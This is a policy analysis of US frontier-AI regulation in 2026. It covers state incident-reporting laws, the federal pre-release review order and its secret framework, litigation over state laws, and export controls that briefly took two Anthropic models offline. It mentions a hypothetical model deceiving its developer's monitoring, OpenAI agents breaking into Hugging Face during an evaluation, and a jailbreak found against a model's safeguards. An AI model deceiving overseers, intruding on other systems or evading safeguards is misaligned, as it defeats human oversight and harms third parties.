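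At 9 a.m. on Monday, 8 February, engineers find strong evidence that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system while serving customers, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident" in all three laws. The others are unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

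In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It has to notify the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 11 February. New York has the same deadline, though its statute also mentions 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred. Investigating for two weeks before making that determination would be risky, because the facts that justify a reasonable belief will usually come first. California gives the developer 15 days from discovery, until 23 February, to notify the Office of Emergency Services.

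If the engineers also see an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours, until Tuesday morning, to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. All three states have this rule, and one call might satisfy all of them if the same authority has jurisdiction.

The developer can keep selling the model throughout. No state requires it to withdraw the model, pause new sign-ups or wait for a reply to its report, though its own framework may commit it to suspending the model in such circumstances. If the repaired model counts as a "substantially modified version", the developer must publish another transparency report when it deploys that version. The framework is supposed to explain how the company decides which modifications are substantial.

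A company that missed the deadline in all three states would risk penalties of up to $1 million in each for a first violation. The $3 million total is a little over half a day's revenue. Federal action may be a more serious consequence. All three states allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, so a report that the company files in Illinois on Thursday could reach the Commerce Department soon afterwards. Unlike the states, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has a power it can use to take a model off the market.

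### When compliance with a federal standard counts

Each of the three laws lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of some of the state's own rules, and the steps are the same in each state. State officials first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state requirement. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it follows that standard, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

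The federal standard does not have to be binding, because a guidance document can qualify. For example, if the Commerce Department published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents and California designated it, California's attorney general could sue a developer that chose to follow the guidance and then breached it.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that the clauses differ in scope. In California and New York, a federal standard can replace only the rules on reporting critical safety incidents. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, however demanding a federal test before release might be. New York also requires developers to send the state copies of the reports they submit to federal authorities. In Illinois, a federal standard can also replace the framework and audit duties,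 but the conditions are stricter. The standard must cover incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits.

One state could therefore accept a federal rule that another could not. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, California could accept that rule because it is stricter than the state's own 15-day limit. New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, probably could not. If Congress chose 48 hours but required no audits, California and New York could accept the rule, but Illinois could not. Only a federal law at least as strict as all three states' laws would provide the uniformity the clauses seem to offer.

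The clauses save developers no work until a qualifying federal standard exists. They may have some value in court, though more for the states than for developers. Courts sometimes find that Congress has implicitly displaced a state law, for instance because nobody could comply with both it and the federal law. Morrison Foerster suggests that a state law is less likely to fail on that ground if it accepts compliance with a federal standard in place of its own requirements. Congress could still displace the state laws expressly, as several proposals covered in a later section would do.

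### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI without waiting for Congress. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), objects that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The only example it names is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier-safety law.

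Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on other grounds.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those that the task force should challenge. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech guarantee. The second category is most likely to affect frontier developers, because SB 53 and its successors consist largely of disclosure duties. A challenger could argue that the state is compelling a company to speak. The states could answer that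 they require factual information about a product's dangers, as regulators do in many industries.

Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. He told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for certain remaining funds from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. Under such a condition, a state that already had an AI law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. The state would not have to repeal the law, so a developer would have to judge whether the state might resume enforcing it after the grant ended.

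Trump also directed two independent regulators to act. He told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. He also told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress, which would leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most data-centre matters and on the states' own use of AI.

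Trump's executive order did not repeal any state law. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but an executive order has the force of law only where the president already has the power to act. Trump cited no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws, and the order was drafted with that limit in mind. It leaves overriding those laws to judges, who might strike them down, to federal agencies, which might issue rules that preempt them, and to Congress.

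Each route to overriding state AI laws has an obstacle. A court can strike down a state law for conflicting with the Constitution or a federal law, but not for conflicting with White House policy alone. An agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it, so the FCC would have to show that its powers over communications extend to AI developers. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a statute that preempts state laws, but it has not done so.

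A developer therefore had to comply with SB 53 throughout 2026. The White House regards some state laws as harmful, but the president's order does not forbid companies to obey them. A developer can publish the transparency report California requires without breaking any federal rule.

### Colorado's law in court

Colorado passed SB 24-205, the law that Trump singled out, in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example when a company uses AI to choose among job applicants. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law would violate its freedom of speech by making it re-engineer its models' outputs to fit the state's views. xAI also made claims under the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal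 protection. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that violations cannot be investigated or penalized if they occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the parties requested the pause because legislation might soon make the lawsuit unnecessary, and that the pause also allows for rules under any successor law.

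On 14 May Colorado repealed its AI Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In xAI's challenge to the original law, the court had given the company 28 days after new legislation or new rules to ask for its injunction or amend its complaint, HR Dive (2026) reported. A federal proposal in July still cited the repealed law as an example of what was wrong with state regulation, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

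*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that by early October the suit was still pending, enforcement was still suspended, and Colorado's attorney general had called a hearing for 26 October on rules for the new law. The federal government had thus taken part in stopping enforcement of a state AI law for months without winning a ruling that the law was invalid. It is hard to say how much its intervention mattered, because xAI had sued before the Justice Department intervened, and Colorado's legislators may have had their own reasons to rewrite the law.

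On 27 July, xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures. The ban was to take effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Justice Department had supported xAI in the case, Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

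Neither case is a good basis for predicting what will happen to SB 53. Colorado regulated the consequences of decisions that companies make with AI, and Minnesota banned a particular use, whereas the frontier laws mostly require documents. The Minnesota ruling also rested largely on xAI's delay, which suggests that a developer's challenge to a state law may fail if it is filed just before the deadline, even if the constitutional argument is strong.

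The fight over state authority has so far had little effect on when models are released. A developer that held back a model until the courts settled the dispute could wait for years, and would avoid only writing a report, which it can do while it tests the model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also influence developers through lawsuits over past harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

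The suit shows how narrow the incident rules in the frontier laws are. A break-in at another company counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury in the ways the law lists, if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceives its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test the developer designed to draw it out. Many harmful events will fall below these thresholds and still give a state grounds to sue under other laws.

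A developer that complies fully with the frontier laws could still face such a suit over damage its models do, because all three states provide that the new duties add to a company's existing legal obligations.

This kind of liability works differently from a rule about releases. California sued four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, so other developers have to guess in the meantime. Their losses could also be much larger than $1 million, because a court can order remedies that depend on the harm. A cautious company may respond by testing its agents in better-isolated systems or adding safeguards before customers can use them, and either can delay a launch. Outsiders would see the delay as the developer's own choice, since no state official would have asked for it.

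## Government review before a model is released

State officials mostly see a developer's documents, and they sue after something has gone wrong. In 2026 the federal government set out to examine the models themselves before release. Congress had not required this by law, so officials relied on voluntary testing agreements with developers and on the June order, which invites developers to submit their most capable models.

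### What review before release means

In a pre-release review, a public body examines a finished or nearly finished model before the developer offers it to customers. Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks. They tell the developer, which can then decide to add safeguards, start with a limited preview or launch on the planned date anyway.

Under a licensing system, the developer could not launch without an official's permission. If the developer instead hired a private security firm to run the tests, it would choose the firm and the questions, and it could keep the result from the government. If officials waited to test the model until after its release, they might well find the problem, but hackers would have had the model for just as long as the testers.

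A government review works almost like a licence if developers have reason to fear how officials will respond when they skip the review or ignore its findings. Much of the argument over the federal scheme is about whether it already works this way.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Well before the June order, CAISI was reviewing unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May 2026 agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

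CAISI cannot make a developer delay a launch, so its tests delay a model only if the developer chooses to wait for the results or to fix problems the testers find.

Trump did not mention CAISI in the June order. The order gives the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, a consulting role in designing the new federal review, but does not list the department among those the NSA must consult about which models are covered. It also doesn't specify whether a CAISI test counts towards the new review. A developer with a CAISI agreement could therefore end up working with two sets of federal testers, both voluntarily.

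In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put that month's order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's reports had given outsiders, including smaller developers, some idea of what federal testers look for.

### The June order, step by step

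Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well on it.

The order's text in the Federal Register describes the test as a "benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", and it covers no other danger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.

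A developer can ask during development whether its model is covered. The order doesn't specify what the developer should send or how soon officials must reply. The developer may not be able to work out the answer alone, because officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The procedure must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, organisations that will get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In another part of the order, Trump tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get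 defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order describes no step after that. It contains no pass mark, no request for a verdict and no instructions for the developer if the testers find something alarming. As the order is written, the developer could launch the model unchanged whatever the testers find.

The clause against mandatory licensing only stops officials from citing the order's section on frontier models as their authority for blocking a release. The order leaves intact agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the export-control powers of BIS. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or never said whether it was covered, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

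### What the 30 days come before

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which comes earlier than public release. Many descriptions of the order instead count the 30 days back from public release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes a review before developers release models "to the public", and news reports used similar words.

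Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 15 April. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the partner release. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, access would begin on 16 March, 45 days later, and the partners would already have been using the model for two weeks.

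The wording fits the government's security aim, because a trusted partner can also leak or misuse a model, and testers who get access after the partners can't prevent that. A developer's total wait is longer than 30 days, because the partners' period comes afterwards and the order sets no limit on its length. The order also doesn't explain how the 30 days would be counted if a developer skipped the partners and went straight to general release.

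A review can last at most thirty days, and it could take only a week. It does not necessarily delay the launch by its full length, because government testers can work while the company's own staff are still testing. The possible overlap depends on how finished the model must be when officials receive it.

### How 90 days became 30

In early May 2026 the White House was considering several kinds of testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that one plan would have required the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. This would have limited which models governments could deploy, but not what developers could sell to everyone else. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access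 to new models without the power to block them. Trump eventually signed something close to that idea.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. He called off the signing after technology executives had assembled at the White House for it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *New AI Executive Order*. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that day that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Taft also attributes the postponement to worries about American competitiveness.

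Politico published a leaked draft the next day, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). Little changed before Trump signed the order on 2 June, but one change was to the length of the government's early access, the number that matters most to a developer's schedule. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access before release to other trusted partners, and that some in industry had wanted 14. The other notable difference, according to BGR, was that the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the designers must consult.

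The invented figures from the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait show why the length matters so much in a voluntary scheme. Waiting cost that developer $20 million a week, and finding out about an official objection in time saved it $400 million. Assume that the whole review adds to the schedule and is certain to bring any objection to light:

| Length of review | Cost of waiting | Joining pays if the risk of a forced withdrawal is above |
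|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $40 million | 0.10 |
| 30 days | $86 million | 0.21 |
| 90 days | $257 million | 0.64 |

A developer with these costs would join a 90-day review only if it thought the government would otherwise probably force the model off the market. Shortening the review to 30 days makes it much easier for officials to attract volunteers without threatening developers, but it also gives testers less time. Neither the order nor the reports on its drafting explain why 30 days should be enough to test a model.

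### What is known about the August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary procedure was complete, without describing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part.

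Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order had tied coverage to a test of hacking ability, which officials can measure. If the reported wording is accurate, the framework leaves more to their judgement, unless the classified benchmark supplies the missing definitions.

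The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap is strange from a security point of view, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two people familiar with the meeting who said officials might include open models later. A company planning an open release for 2027 therefore can't be sure the exemption will still apply.

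During a review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires that it be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office's approval would settle the matter. Axios also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

That last request makes sense for the testers, since results from an early version may not apply to the product customers get. But it also makes it harder for the developer to run the review alongside its own work, because once the model is nearly ready, there may be little left to do during the 30 days except wait.

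Some people in the industry complained to Mitchell that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody understood well what would put a model "in the penalty box". Others said the framework was meant to change as the technology develops. Revising it can keep it relevant for longer, but developers can plan around it only if they hear about the revisions.

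### The dispute over secrecy

The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell also heard the secrecy justified on the grounds that it protected national security and that the document was still evolving.

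People who rarely agree about regulation criticised the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it disappointing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

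Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large developers that have read the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. In Stern's study of medical devices, later entrants got through review much faster once the regulator had published guidance. AI newcomers can't benefit in that way while the framework is secret. Many of them may not need guidance yet, though, because Axios' sources expected companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework.

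There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the review secret. If the list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking were public, foreign intelligence services would know where to try to steal the model. A published test might also help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But these arguments apply much less to how long officials have to answer a developer or how they choose partners.

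#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on threats to democratic government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The act lets anyone request federal records, with exemptions for matters such as national security and confidential business information.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the June order classifies only the benchmarking, not the procedure built around it. It also lists people who had to make decisions without seeing the rules, including investors, independent testers and state legislators voting on AI standards. Secrecy also makes it harder for states to accept a federal standard in place of their own rules, because officials can't judge whether a federal document is equivalent if they aren't allowed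 to read it.

The agencies' first response, 132 pages handed over in mid-September, revealed little. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that it disclosed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

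That refusal came in a letter dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which show that the government withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May, which it also withheld.

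The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption protects classified information, but the White House official treated the framework as unclassified when defending its secrecy in August. Officials might have classified it afterwards, or the official might have been speaking imprecisely. The third ground usually protects advice given before a decision, but the White House had declared this document complete and gone through it with outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims,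 and the framework was still unpublished.

### Which models have gone through it

Neither the government nor any developer has publicly named a model that completed a review under the August framework. The best evidence that officials are using some version of the process is the index of withheld records. It lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release.

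The earliest of these messages were sent in late June, more than a month before the date on the framework. In those same days, Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to partners. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished writing the procedure for it. They continued to do so afterwards, as the last message came nearly seven weeks after the framework's date.

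The process involves more than choosing partners, and the index doesn't name the models or show that government testers had any of them for 30 days first. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were "moving through the secret review process now", but states this as a belief based on the pace of releases. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports another possible sign of such reviews. According to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss both the voluntary tests and OpenAI's upcoming models.

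To measure the delay, an outsider would need to know when a developer gave the government its model and when it would otherwise have given the model to partners. Nobody has published either date for any model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework caused any delay, or how many days it lasted.

### Whether a voluntary review can be compulsory in effect

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Others go further and argue that developers have no real choice, though some of their premises are better supported than others.

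The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview together create a "de facto gating mechanism". The argument assumes that a developer has to ask officials if it can't tell whether its model is covered, though developers are free not to ask. The assumption is sound for a model near the secret threshold, but weaker for the most capable models, whose developers can guess that their models are covered.

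The next premise is that asking officials changes the developer's position. Officials then know that the model exists, what it can do and perhaps when the company hopes to launch it, and they will notice if the company then declines the review. This is very plausible, although the government could learn much of this from a CAISI test or press reports.

The argument also depends on officials being able to act on what they know, and they clearly can. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, BIS gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. The government can also buy from other companies instead, as Levi and colleagues warned.

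Finally, officials must be more likely to use these powers against a company that declines the review, or developers must at least believe so. There is less evidence for this condition than for the others, and no developer is publicly known to have suffered for declining a review. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) points out that the administration has previously retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology, but those disputes were not about testing before release. The directive to Anthropic also doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses the framework, because officials had not yet written the framework at the time.

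Fear of retaliation can influence a developer even without proof. Suppose the developer in the invented example puts the risk of a forced withdrawal at 0.1 if it takes part in a four-week review and at 0.3 if it declines. Taking part has an expected cost of $90 million: $80 million in lost revenue and $10 million for dealing with a possible objection. Declining has an expected cost of $150 million, so the developer takes part even though nobody has ordered it to. If declining didn't raise the risk above 0.1, its expected cost would be only $50 million. The developer would then skip the review, so the fear of retaliation accounts for the whole four-week delay.

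The main reply is that companies can decline, and have good reasons to take part even without pressure. NSA specialists may find a dangerous ability that the company's own staff missed. A developer can deal with an objection far more cheaply before launch than after customers have built products on the model. By helping to choose partners, the government can bring in hospitals, banks and utilities that need better defences. People at leading AI companies told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House's effort, and three of those companies later helped shape the framework by commenting on a draft.

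This reply shows that taking part in a review doesn't prove coercion, but it doesn't show that companies are free to refuse, since a developer can welcome a review and still be afraid to turn it down. If a leading developer declined a review, released its model and kept its government contracts, that would be evidence against coercion. Without such a case, the claim that review is compulsory in practice is plausible for the few companies with the most to lose, but unproven.

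If the claim is right, a developer may be worse off than under an openly mandatory system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A licensing statute could give an applicant published criteria, a deadline and a right to challenge a denial in court. The June order gives none of these to a developer that feels unable to refuse the review, and if the developer sued, officials could truthfully say that they had not required it to take part.

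## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's June order disclaims any mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that evening. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the US government had never before explicitly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model. Officials lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

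### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Any customer could use Fable 5, which had filters to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

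According to two accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew about the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release it. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected, which does not amount to permission.

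Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, Herrera and Nolan report. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that cyberattacks pose to banks. Jassy told Bessent that the concern applied to every developer's frontier models. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

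Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. When they asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm, it quickly did so, according to a source on Anthropic's side. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

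Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says this effort lasted about 24 hours. But a source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

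Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not promise to pull the model. Bessent told him this was a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials may have seen Amodei's request for more time as close to a refusal because the deadline was 90 minutes.

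The binding order came the same day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and customers had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals became a ban on everyone

Export controls are rules on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets most of the rules for items with both civilian and military uses. These rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. If an item needs a licence for a particular destination or buyer, selling it without one is illegal.

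An engineer in Texas might show controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, who could then use them at home. The regulations treat this as an export to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a "deemed export". American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the engineer could show the designs to a colleague with a green card.

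Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including its own staff (a "deemed export"). It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

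To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship or immigration status. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to people inside the United States, such as a Canadian student in Seattle. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

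Some of the harm to American customers thus came from the lack of notice. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic could perhaps have asked business customers to certify which staff were eligible, although checking millions of individual users would have been much harder. Mythos 5 had only a few, carefully chosen customers, but they could also have foreign employees.

R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track by serial number. A model on its developer's own servers does have a chokepoint, because the developer can cut off access, and Anthropic did so within hours. But Anthropic had no way to cut off some people while keeping access open for others.

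### How the models came back

On Sunday, 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's senior technical staff had gone to Washington for talks, but these had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build them.

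Commerce reopened access in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

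| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's approved list |
| From 1 July | Any customer | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first because the government could choose its users. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to its other domestic and foreign partners. The order no longer required this coordination, so any further wait for those partners was due to informal agreement or Anthropic's own caution.

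Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Officials had thus accepted a fix for a particular weakness without requiring safeguards that nobody could bypass.

They had also obtained promises. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's agreement to:

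- look for security risks itself and report them;
- work with the government on release protocols for current and future models;
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. The promise on release protocols could matter most for later launches, because it covers models that the June letter didn't. The published accounts don't explain what it requires, so Anthropic might only have to discuss its plans with officials, or might in practice need their agreement on a release date.

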